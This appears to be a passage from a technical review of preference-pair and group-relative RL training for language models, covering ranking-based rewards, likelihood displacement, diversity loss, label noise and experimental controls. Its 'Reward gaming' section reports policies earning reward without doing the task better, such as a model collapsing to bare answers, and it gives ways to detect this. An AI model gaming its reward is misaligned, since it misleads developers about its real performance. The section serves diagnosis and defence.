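On mathematics, where each answer is right or wrong, the method and GRPO performed about the same, averaging 47.4% and 47.0% over five benchmarks. Counting a tie as a full win also changes how much each prompt matters. If a fraction $p$ of the group is correct, a correct answer's advantage is $p(1-p)$ and a wrong answer's is $-p^2$. Both are $p$ times what subtracting the mean from rewards of 1 and 0 would give, so hard prompts have less influence. Counting a tie as half a win removes this effect.

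### Learning from uniform groups

Ranking a verifier's rewards doesn't help when every answer in a group gets the same reward, because the answers all tie. In *From Absolute to Relative*, Niu, He and colleagues (2026) found that such groups become more common as training succeeds. On problems of medium difficulty, the share of groups with both correct and wrong answers fell from about 60% at the start of GRPO training to about 40% near the end.

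Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards (RLRR), takes an order from a second judge. It sorts correct answers above wrong ones, then sorts the correct ones by length in bands of 2,048 tokens, shortest first. The judge's ranking settles what remains, namely the order within each band and the order of the wrong answers. When a verifier is available, the reward for the answer of rank $k$ is

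$$c + 0.1\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{G}{k} - 1\right),$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The added term is never more than 0.1, so a correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one. Another version drops $c$ and uses ranks alone, with evenly spaced rewards from 1 for the best answer to 0 for the worst.

A correct answer could still get a negative advantage if it ranks low in a strong group. RLRR therefore raises any correct answer's advantage to at least −0.001 and lowers any wrong answer's to at most 0.001. The table shows the effect in a uniform group of eight, assuming the developer divides by the standard deviation as GRPO does.

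| Rank | Added reward | Advantage before the cap | All answers correct | All answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.093 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.076 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.054 | −0.13 | −0.001 | −0.13 |
| 6 | 0.032 | −0.71 | −0.001 | −0.71 |
| 7 | 0.014 | −1.20 | −0.001 | −1.20 |
| 8 | 0 | −1.58 | −0.001 | −1.58 |

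When every answer is correct, the policy learns to favour the top four and leaves the others almost unchanged. When every answer is wrong, it learns only what to avoid. In these uniform groups, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor of 0.1, so the ranks produce full-size advantages instead of the minor correction they make in a mixed group.

Any reward model can supply the ranking, but Niu and colleagues trained one specifically for ranking. Their Ranking Reward Model reads four answers together and outputs their order. In its training data, correct answers rank above wrong ones, and a conventional reward model's scores order the rest. Where those scores put a wrong answer above a correct one, a stronger language model supplies the ranking instead. A group of eight takes two passes, so the model never compares answers from different halves of the group.

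### RLRR's results and ablations

Niu and colleagues trained two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. DAPO, one of their baselines, discards uniform groups.

| Model | Method | Mathematics | Logic puzzles | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | GRPO | 53.4% | 12.5% | 6,943 |
| 1.5 billion | DAPO | 54.0% | 17.6% | 9,536 |
| 1.5 billion | RLRR, correctness plus ranks | 55.4% | 24.8% | 6,484 |
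| 1.5 billion | RLRR, ranks alone | 55.5% | 18.8% | 6,727 |
| 8 billion | GRPO | 62.9% | 54.3% | 6,567 |
| 8 billion | DAPO | 64.2% | 63.3% | 5,871 |
| 8 billion | RLRR, correctness plus ranks | 65.9% | 64.8% | 5,025 |
| 8 billion | RLRR, ranks alone | 64.1% | 61.9% | 5,287 |

Training on ranks as well as correctness beat GRPO by 2 to 3 points in mathematics and by more than 10 in logic, with shorter answers. But the Ranking Reward Model's rankings account for little of this gain. In an ablation with the smaller model, Niu and colleagues kept correct answers above wrong ones but shuffled the order among the correct answers and among the wrong ones. Over four mathematics benchmarks, GRPO averaged 36.3%, the random order 37.5% and the Ranking Reward Model's order 38.0%, so random ranks produced 1.2 of the 1.7 points gained.

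Niu and colleagues credit the strict priority for correct answers, but GRPO's rewards already put correct answers above wrong ones. The cap on advantages is a more likely explanation, assuming the random version kept it. In a group whose answers are all correct or all wrong, random advantages average out to zero without the cap. The cap gives the policy a net push towards its answers when all are correct and away from them when all are wrong, even without a ranking.

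Group size matters too. The table shows averages over eight mathematics benchmarks for the smaller model, trained on a different dataset.

| Answers per prompt | GRPO | RLRR |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.1% | 54.5% |
| 8 | 54.3% | 55.3% |
| 16 | 55.4% | 55.4% |

RLRR's advantage disappears with sixteen answers per group, probably because fewer groups of that size are uniform. The method is still useful when sampling takes a lot of compute, because RLRR with eight answers matched GRPO with sixteen, and the ranking model added only about 9% to GRPO's computing time for the same group size.

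Removing the rule that puts correct answers first cut average accuracy over six benchmarks from 47.1% to 45.7%. Removing the length rule left accuracy almost unchanged at 47.2% and made answers about 5% longer, so this rule mainly saves tokens.

For creative and professional writing, which has no verifier, Niu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with ranks alone. Converting one reward model's scores to ranks raised the result on WritingBench from 72.9 to 73.6, and converting another's raised it from 73.1 to 74.7. Switching to their own ranking model raised it to 81.3. The two smaller gains come from replacing scores with ranks, since the reward model stayed the same. The rise to 81.3 also reflects a different judge trained on different data.

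### Ranking answers by direct comparison

Sorting answers by score can't help if the scores barely distinguish them. This often happens with generative reward models, which are language models that write out an assessment before giving a verdict. The score is usually the probability the model assigns to its verdict, but the written reasoning has usually determined the verdict by then, so the probability is close to 0 or 1. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, trained such a model to judge single answers and found that 88% of its probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9.

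Ranking-Based Reward Construction has the model compare answers two at a time and counts each answer's wins. In one version, every answer in the group is compared with every other. In another, each answer is compared with a fixed set of answers from a reference policy, called anchors. The reward is 0.1 for each win. The developer can also repeat each comparison and take a majority vote.

Comparisons within a group can form a cycle. Suppose answer 1 beats answer 2 by 7 votes to 1, answer 2 beats answer 3 by 6 to 2, and answer 3 beats answer 1 by 5 to 3. Each has one win, so their rewards tie. Wang and colleagues look for the order that contradicts the fewest votes, using a quick approximation that accepts the clearest results first. Here it accepts 1 over 2 and 2 over 3, so 1 must rank above 3 despite losing to it 5 to 3. Resolving cycles this way raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 0.6 points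 with a smaller reward model and 1.9 with a larger one.

The table shows results for a Llama 3.1 policy with 8 billion parameters, trained with reward models of the same size. WildBench is another test of open-ended chat.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional reward model's score | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 8.2 hours |
| Verdict probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 10.5 hours |
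| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 13.2 hours |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 10.6 hours |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes each | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 11.8 hours |

Extra computation alone does not explain the improvement. With a smaller reward model and the same number of calls, averaging verdict probabilities scored 30.1 on AlpacaEval 2, while using wins within the group scored 36.4. However, the probability baseline compares each answer with a single reference answer, while the ranking methods compare it with seven or eight opponents. Some of the gain may therefore come from the variety of opponents rather than the switch from probabilities to wins. Averaging probabilities over the same opponents would separate the two effects. Pref-GRPO's win-rate rewards for images, described earlier, leave a similar question open.

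Wang and colleagues also argue for keeping the size of rewards. They show that if rewards are a linear function of true quality, GRPO's advantages equal those computed from true quality. They say that win counts preserve the gaps in quality between answers, since a much better answer should beat more opponents. But win counts don't preserve these gaps within a group when the comparisons are consistent. Eight answers in a strict order have 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, whatever the gaps between them, and after GRPO's normalisation these counts are proportional to GOPO's advantages.

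Comparing answers with anchors preserves more information about how much the answers differ in quality. Two answers of similar quality beat nearly the same anchors, and an excellent answer may beat several more. But if the policy improves until all its answers beat all the anchors, every answer in the group gets the same reward.

### The cost of direct comparisons

Wang and colleagues present anchors as a way to save comparisons, but at their settings anchors require more comparisons. For $m$ answers, comparing every pair takes $m(m-1)/2$ calls, while comparing each answer with each of $n$ anchors takes $mn$. With eight answers and eight anchors, that is 28 calls for all pairs and 64 for anchors, or 224 and 512 with eight votes per comparison. Anchors save calls only when there are fewer than $(m-1)/2$, which means at most three for a group of eight. The anchor runs still finished sooner,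 so training time must have depended on more than the number of calls.

| Method | 8 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 28 | 120 | 2,016 |
| Merge sort, at most | 17 | 49 | 321 |
| Eight anchors | 64 | 128 | 512 |
| One answer from the group as reference | 7 | 15 | 63 |
| Separate score for each answer | 8 | 16 | 64 |

The methods that need fewer comparisons lose information. Merge sort assumes that the judge's comparisons are consistent, so one mistake can misplace several answers. Comparing each answer with a single reference only divides the group into better and worse. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *IRPM* that earlier work on knockout tournaments and single reference answers did not measure how much these shortcuts reduce performance.

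Song and colleagues use comparisons to train the judge, so that policy training doesn't need them. For each pair in a preference dataset, the judge writes several critiques of each answer, ending each critique with a score. In one version, a critique of the preferred answer earns a reward equal to the share of the rejected answer's scores that are lower than its own. Critiques of the rejected answer are rewarded for giving low scores. The trained judge then scores answers one at a time. On three benchmarks it beat earlier judges of this kind by an average of 2.8%, and policies trained with it did better than those trained with comparison-based judges, with much less computation. Direct comparison is therefore most attractive for small groups, or when no reliable judge of single answers exists.

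### Programs with no known best solution

Some tasks provide exact scores, but the range of those scores can differ widely between test instances. In AtCoder's heuristic programming contests, for example, a program might have to find a short route through many cities, and nobody knows the best possible result. In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions Can Improve LLMs*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained models on 12 such tasks, running each program on 10 test instances. Scores might range over thousands of points on one instance and tens on another, so an average of raw scores mostly reflects the first.

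RiVER ranks the programs separately on each instance, converts the ranks to rewards and averages the rewards. In a group of eight valid programs without ties, the rewards from best to worst would be 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3, −0.5 and −0.5, and a program that fails gets −1. First place gets a much larger reward because a group often contains many variants of one ordinary approach, and their combined effect on training can outweigh that of a single better program. If two programs tie for first, each gets 0.5, so copies don't receive the extra reward for first place.

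Lin and colleagues compared several rewards using groups of sixteen answers. The table shows the contest rating, then the average accuracy on three benchmarks of ordinary programming problems with exact answers.

| Reward | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | GLM-Z1, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 845; 48.6% | 805; 42.8% |
| Raw scores | 903; 48.7% | 886; 44.7% |
| Scores normalised on each instance | 935; 48.2% | 929; 44.7% |
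| Evenly spaced ranks on each instance | 960; 48.5% | 931; 43.9% |
| RiVER | 987; 51.0% | 962; 46.2% |

Replacing raw scores with evenly spaced ranks raised the rating, and normalising the scores on each instance alone gave more than half of that gain for Qwen3 and nearly all of it for GLM-Z1. Most of the benefit therefore came from putting the instances on a common scale, which can be done without discarding the size of the scores. On ordinary programming problems, evenly spaced ranks did little, and only the extra reward for the top-ranked answer brought a consistent improvement.

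That extra reward suits tasks where a program measures the result exactly. With a noisy reward model, an answer often ranks first because the model scored it too high, and a bonus for first place would amplify that error.

### When to keep the size of the scores

The audit of labelled pairs described earlier can help in choosing between ranks and scores. If people agree with the reward model more often as the score gap grows, the size of the gap is informative, and evenly spaced ranks discard that information. If agreement is well above 50% but hardly depends on the gap, ranks lose little useful information. If agreement falls at the largest gaps, ranks limit the harm from extreme scores, although they can't correct a wrong order.

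Ranks are a poor choice when most answers in a group are equally good. Suppose seven answers score about 1 and a harmful one scores 0. GRPO gives the seven an advantage of about 0.38 each and the harmful answer −2.65. GOPO ranks the seven by tiny differences and gives them advantages from 2 down to −1.43, so it discourages three acceptable answers. Scoring noise reverses small differences most often, although Choi and colleagues intend GOPO to amplify differences that are "small but reliable".

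A developer can also compromise between full scores and evenly spaced ranks. One way is to treat close scores as ties and give them their average rank. Another is to replace each score with the answer's expected number of wins under the Bradley–Terry model, which is the sum of $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$ over the other answers. The table shows the advantages from both methods for example B, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, as in GRPO. For the first method, the tied groups are rollouts 1 to 3, rollouts 4 and 5, and rollouts 6 and 7.

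| Rollout | Score | Advantage with close scores tied | Expected wins out of 7 | Advantage from expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.13 | 5.46 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.13 | 5.20 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.13 | 5.06 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0 | 3.74 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0 | 3.59 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.1 | −0.91 | 2.59 | −0.54 |
| 7 | −0.2 | −0.91 | 2.21 | −0.77 |
| 8 | −3.0 | −1.59 | 0.16 | −1.97 |

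Both methods keep the top three answers close together and limit the influence of rollout 8. Rollout 8's expected wins can't fall below zero, so a score of −30 would have almost the same effect as −3.0. Tying close scores requires only an estimate of the noise, while expected wins require scores on roughly the Bradley–Terry scale. If the reward model's score gaps are too large, the expected wins approach whole numbers and the advantages approach evenly spaced ranks.

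## Recognising when training on the pairs goes wrong

The loss can fall steadily while the policy gets worse, because it depends only on the margin between the two answers in a preference pair. Each kind of failure shows up differently in the training logs, but only if the developer records more than the loss.

### Preferred answers that become less likely

The margin grows even when the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. Suppose that, relative to the reference policy, the log-probability of the preferred answer has fallen by 4 and that of the rejected answer by 10. The margin is 6, and with $\beta$ = 0.1 the loss is 0.44. This is lower than the 0.47 in the first section's example, where the preferred answer became 20 times as likely. In this case the preferred answer is 2% as likely as before, and answers outside the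 pair have gained the lost probability.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They trace it mainly to pairs whose two answers have similar hidden states, the internal vectors a model uses to predict each next token. The model compares its hidden state with a fixed vector for each token, and training on a pair moves the state along the difference between the preferred and rejected tokens' vectors.

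In a one-dimensional example, let the token vectors be −3 for "Never", −2 for "No" and 2 for "Yes". Preferring "No" to "Never" moves the state by −2 − (−3) = 1, which is towards "Yes":

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 90% | 25% |
| Never (rejected) | 5% | 0.5% |
| Yes | 5% | 75% |

The margin has grown by 1, so the loss has fallen. Razin and colleagues saw the same thing when they trained a 1-billion-parameter model on a single prompt. The probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, while the probability of "Yes" rose. Displacement can also be harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but variants such as a lower-case "yes" took its place.

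Their largest experiment resembles sorting a small group. They sampled two answers to each unsafe prompt, labelled refusals as preferred over other answers, and used a reward model to break ties. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. DPO was supposed to make the models refuse more often, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Sorting a whole group by score also produces many pairs in which both answers are good or both are bad.

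To find the risky pairs, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden states over each answer, giving $H_w$ for the preferred answer and $H_l$ for the rejected one, and calculate

$$H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2.$$

Training on the highest-scoring pairs made preferred answers much less likely, while training on the lowest-scoring pairs made them more likely. The number of edits separating the two answers in a pair did not predict this drop. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates. Adding an ordinary imitation loss on the preferred answers also prevented the drop, but it raised refusal rates less. Refusal rates fell again when more than 15% of the pairs were kept, so the filter has to discard most of the data.

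Later work offers gentler remedies. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the push on a rejected answer by an amount that depends on the pair's current probabilities. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that a few outlier tokens cause much of the fall, and adds a regularisation term to limit it. The cause is not fully settled. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several studies attribute it to similar answers but measure similarity in different ways.

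A developer should log $d(y_w)$ and $d(y_l)$ separately, not just their difference. The log can look healthy early on, as in *ACPO* (2026), which trained models on images and text. There, $d(y_w)$ rose briefly under DPO and then declined markedly after step 1,000. The log should also cover a fixed set of good answers to held-out prompts, because *DPO-Shift* (2025) found displacement on test data too. Freshly sampled answers can hide the problem, since the average of $d(y)$ over the policy's own samples is its KL divergence from the reference policy, which is never negative. If $d(y_w)$ falls on the fixed set, the developer should check held-out accuracy, because the policy may have shifted probability to other good answers.

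### The same problem in GRPO

GRPO also lowers the probability of wrong answers, which can keep the probability of correct ones from rising. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, tested this one mathematics question at a time. For each question, they started from the same parameters, made one GRPO update on eight rollouts and measured the change in log-probability of the correct ones. On some questions, the log-probability of the correct answers rose only slightly or fell. When they removed the part of the update that makes wrong answers less likely, many of these gains were several times larger.

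The wrong answers to these questions were often nearly right, or right but in the wrong format, so penalising every token in them also penalised steps they shared with the correct answers. But removing all penalties is a poor remedy, because it lowered one model's average over five benchmarks from 41.1% to 39.8%.

Deng and colleagues instead removed or reduced the penalty on tokens whose hidden states most resembled those in correct answers. This helped correct answers more than sparing the same number of random tokens did. Average accuracy rose by 0.8 to 2.4 points across five training set-ups. The largest gain is weak evidence because it came entirely from the two smallest tests, where the model solved six more problems out of 70. On the three larger tests combined, the model did slightly worse than with GRPO.

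Their one-update test is useful during any training run that uses a pair loss. The developer recalculates the log-probabilities of a batch's preferred answers just after training on that batch. If many have fallen, the update has made the model less likely to give answers that the labels mark as preferred.

When a model searches the web or a database over several turns, the problem can end a run. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes three phases. At first, the log-probability of correct answers stays flat while the reward rises. In one run, it then declined slowly from about step 60 to step 120 while the reward kept rising and gradients stayed stable. After that, it dropped sharply, gradients exploded and the reward collapsed.

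By step 140 of these runs, about 60% of wrong answers began with a search that retrieved the same documents as the first search in a correct answer, yet GRPO penalised these good searches. Answer length and the share of valid searches barely changed before the collapse, so a developer watching only those measures would have had no warning.

The remedy adds a loss for answers with a zero or positive advantage. When the total log-probability of a search or reasoning turn falls, this loss penalises the tokens responsible. With a weight of 0.01, it delayed the collapse from about step 200 to step 220, and with 0.2 the run was still stable at step 500. Accuracy over seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 33.6% to 44.1% for a 3-billion-parameter model, and from 39.6% to 48.3% for a 7-billion-parameter model. The baseline scores come from the best GRPO checkpoints before collapse, so the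 gains are not just the result of comparing against a collapsed model.

### Loss of diversity

A policy can become more reliable on questions it already solves while it stops solving others that it used to solve occasionally. Pass@1 then rises while pass@k stalls or falls. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) attributes this to the reward not specifying how to divide probability among correct answers. Training reinforces the solutions that the policy samples most, which makes them even more common. A valid approach that appears in 5% of answers is missing from 66% of groups of eight, and those groups don't directly reinforce it.

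Another mechanism is probability squeezing, to which *SPS* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes limited exploration in GRPO. Pushing one token down raises every other token's score in proportion to that token's current probability, so the most likely token gains most. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and training pushes the last one down with a step size of 1. The probabilities become 95.6%, 4.3% and 0.2%, so the middle token loses about half its probability even though training did not penalise it directly.

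For whole answers, the upward and downward pushes offset each other. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* proves that if each possible answer had its own adjustable score, GRPO would leave the scores of unsampled answers unchanged, because the advantages in a group sum to zero. A pair loss has the same property, since it pushes the two answers equally hard in opposite directions. Squeezing can still happen at points in the text that only wrong answers reach, because no upward push offsets the downward one there.

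Huo and colleagues measured pass@128 on five olympiad-level mathematics tests with 30 questions each. The table shows averages over the five tests. Their remedy, SPS, alternates GRPO with short phases of imitation learning on the policy's own less likely rollouts.

| Model | Training questions | Before training | GRPO | SPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 3,000 | 40.0% | 36.7% | 42.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 5,000 | 40.0% | 36.0% | 45.3% |
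| 1.5 billion | 10,000 | 40.0% | 37.3% | 45.3% |
| 7 billion | 3,000 | 34.7% | 48.0% | 50.0% |
| 7 billion | 5,000 | 34.7% | 50.7% | 48.7% |
| 7 billion | 10,000 | 34.7% | 47.3% | 51.3% |

GRPO lowered pass@128 for the smaller model but raised it for the larger one, so the drop is not inevitable. SPS usually helped, but Huo and colleagues overstate this when they say it did so "consistently". With the larger model and 5,000 questions, SPS reduced pass@128 by 2 points and average pass@1 from 8.7% to 5.6%. This may be because the imitation phase can raise the probability of wrong answers as well as correct ones.

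*Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* tested how the relative weight of correct and wrong answers affects training. GRPO training on MATH raised a 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 but lowered its pass@256 on two of three benchmarks. Multiplying the advantages of correct answers by 10 made the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its choices are, fall fastest. Dividing them by 10 kept entropy high, improved on GRPO and roughly preserved the original pass@256, though it could make training unstable later.

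Entropy alone is not a reliable guide, because raising it directly led to worse performance and repetitive text. The developer should also measure pass@1 and pass@k on held-out questions. If c of n sampled answers to a question are correct, an unbiased estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If two of 32 sampled answers are correct, pass@8 is 44%. A pair loss doesn't necessarily reduce diversity, since AMIR-GRPO improved pass@4 more than pass@1.

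### Memorised label noise

A low training loss doesn't show that the labels contain anything worth learning. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) randomly chose which answer to label as preferred in each training pair from a human preference dataset. They then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on these pairs with DPO for three passes. The training loss fell almost to zero, while the loss on validation pairs with the original labels rose substantially.

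A reward model that started from the same checkpoint did not fit the random labels, and its loss stayed near the level of guessing. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the output layers. The reward model's output layer has about 2,000 parameters, while DPO uses the language model's, which has about 103 million. The experiment shows that DPO can easily memorise noise, but three passes at one learning rate don't rule out that a reward model could too.

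The training run should log loss and accuracy (the share of pairs with a positive margin) on pairs from held-out prompts. A widening gap between the training and held-out figures indicates memorisation. If both sets are labelled with the same reward, this test catches random labelling errors but not consistent ones, so the held-out set should include some human-labelled pairs, such as those from the audit before training.

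Zhang and colleagues also trained a larger model on preferences with a known share of labels flipped. The table shows how often its answers beat those of the starting policy, according to the reward model that supplied the original labels.

| Method | No flips | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on fixed pairs | 78.6% | 66.0% | 52.1% |
| DPO with added soft labels | 82.7% | 71.4% | 54.2% |
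| Three rounds of sampling, ranking and DPO | 84.3% | 67.2% | 16.8% |

The soft labels are probabilities from a separately trained reward model. They helped at every noise level, while a fixed amount of label smoothing did worse than plain DPO at 30% noise. Repeated rounds gave the best results with clean labels, but at 45% noise the results worsened with each round. A win rate of 16.8% suggests that the reward model had learned a partly reversed order, which each round then reinforced. Making fewer passes over the same pairs should also limit memorisation, although Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

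### Reward gaming

In reward gaming, the policy learns to earn reward without doing the task better. Gupta and Joshi point out that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers. A pair loss does the same. Once every answer in a group uses the same shortcut, the group gives no pairs, so the ranking can no longer correct the problem.

A model can exploit the reward even when the verifier makes no mistakes. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a model trained with GRPO on a single example for which bare final answers earned a high reward. Within 58 steps, the average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46. Accuracy then fell from 65.0% to 48.4% on MATH-500 and from 39.8% to 25.3% on AMC problems.

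To detect gaming, the developer compares the training reward with a measure of quality that the policy has not been trained on, such as human judgments or a different reward model. If the training reward keeps rising while this measure falls, that is a warning sign. The number of pairs per group can fall because of gaming or because the policy has mastered the prompts, and reading a sample of the highest-reward answers usually shows which. If the policy is gaming the reward, the developer can correct the reward and resume from a checkpoint saved before quality began to fall, since more training on the same pairs would reinforce the gaming.

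### Drift in answer length

Answers may grow longer or shorter because the reward favours length, or because of how the loss counts tokens. If the margin sums log-probabilities, lowering the log-probability of each token in a rejected answer by 0.01 widens the margin by 10 when the answer has 1,000 tokens, but by only 1 when it has 100. The easiest way to reduce the loss can therefore be to make long rejected answers slightly less likely, which favours shorter answers. Long preferred answers have the opposite effect.

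Length limits can also cause drift. When Deng and colleagues trained a reasoning model on mathematics with a context window of about 4,000 tokens, its responses became steadily shorter. Gupta and Joshi report that penalising answers for being cut off adds noise to the reward. Leaving these answers out of the loss helps when the limit is short but not when it is long.

The developer should log the average length of preferred and rejected answers, the share of answers that are cut off, and the average length of the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts. A change in these measures is worrying if quality does not improve with it, or if preferred answers become consistently longer or shorter than rejected ones. Averaging log-probabilities over tokens removes the length effect caused by summing them, and pairing answers of similar length reduces the effect of a length bias in the reward.

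### Pairs that go stale

Stored pairs go out of date as the policy changes, which is mainly a risk when a developer trains on them for a long time.

A simple check is to keep some old rollouts out of the pairs and compare their average log-probability per token under the current policy with that of newly sampled answers to the same prompts. A growing gap means the old answers no longer represent the policy. Answers used in training are less suitable for this check because the loss directly pushes their probabilities up or down.

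The remedy is to sample new groups more often, but the evidence for it is indirect. In experiments with clean labels, Zhang and colleagues found an average win rate of 63.3% for DPO on fixed pairs and 72.7% after three rounds with fresh answers ranked by a separate reward model. Ranking the fresh answers by the policy's own margins instead gave 66.8%. Fresh answers therefore explain at most 3.5 of the 9.4 points gained, and better ranking explains the rest. Even those 3.5 points may partly come from choosing the best and worst of eight answers.

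### Warning signs

| Failure | What the log shows | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood displacement | Margin rises while $d(y_w)$ falls on fixed answers | Drop pairs with similar answers, or add an imitation loss |
| Loss of diversity | Pass@1 rises while pass@k stalls or falls | Reduce the weight on correct answers, watching for instability |
| Memorised noise | Training loss falls while held-out pair loss rises | Use soft labels and fewer passes |
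| Reward gaming | Reward rises while independent quality scores fall | Correct the reward and return to an earlier checkpoint |
| Length drift | Length changes without a gain in quality | Average per token, or match pairs by length |
| Stale pairs | Old rollouts become much less likely than new ones | Sample new groups |

### A minimal test of whether the pairs help

A run can avoid all these failures and still gain nothing from its preference pairs. Four versions of the run are enough to find out:

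1. GRPO alone.
2. GRPO alone, with its step size adjusted so that the policy drifts as far from the reference policy as in run 3.
3. GRPO with the pair loss.
4. GRPO with the pair loss, but with the rewards shuffled within each group before sorting. GRPO's own advantages still use the real rewards.

All four versions start from the same checkpoint and use the same reward, prompts and group size. They can share the rollouts for the first update, but after that each policy must sample its own. If the developer trains with DPO on stored groups, they can all use the same rollouts throughout.

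Run 2 is necessary because a change to the loss can do nothing more than move the policy further, as GOPO's larger steps did. Choi and colleagues note that the drift from one small update grows roughly with the square of the step size, so if the pair loss increases the drift per step by 44%, GRPO needs steps about 20% larger to match it.

Shuffling keeps the number of pairs and the sizes of their reward gaps the same but removes the link between reward and quality. When each answer in a pair is equally likely to be preferred, the best margin is zero, so the shuffled loss pulls the policy back towards the reference policy's relative probabilities, much like an extra drift penalty. If runs 3 and 4 beat GRPO by similar amounts, the gain does not come from the order of the answers. If run 3 beats run 4 but not run 2, the correct order is better than a random one but does not improve on a well-tuned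 GRPO run. In the RLRR experiments, a random order produced most of the gain over GRPO.

Each version needs training runs with several random seeds. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two three-seed averages must be about 2.3 points to be significant at the usual 95% level. The threshold falls to about 1.5 points with five seeds and 0.9 with ten. AMIR-GRPO's average gains were 1.3 to 1.8 points, so three seeds would probably be too few to confirm them. The developer should choose settings and checkpoints on a validation set, then compare pass@1 and pass@k once on separate test questions.
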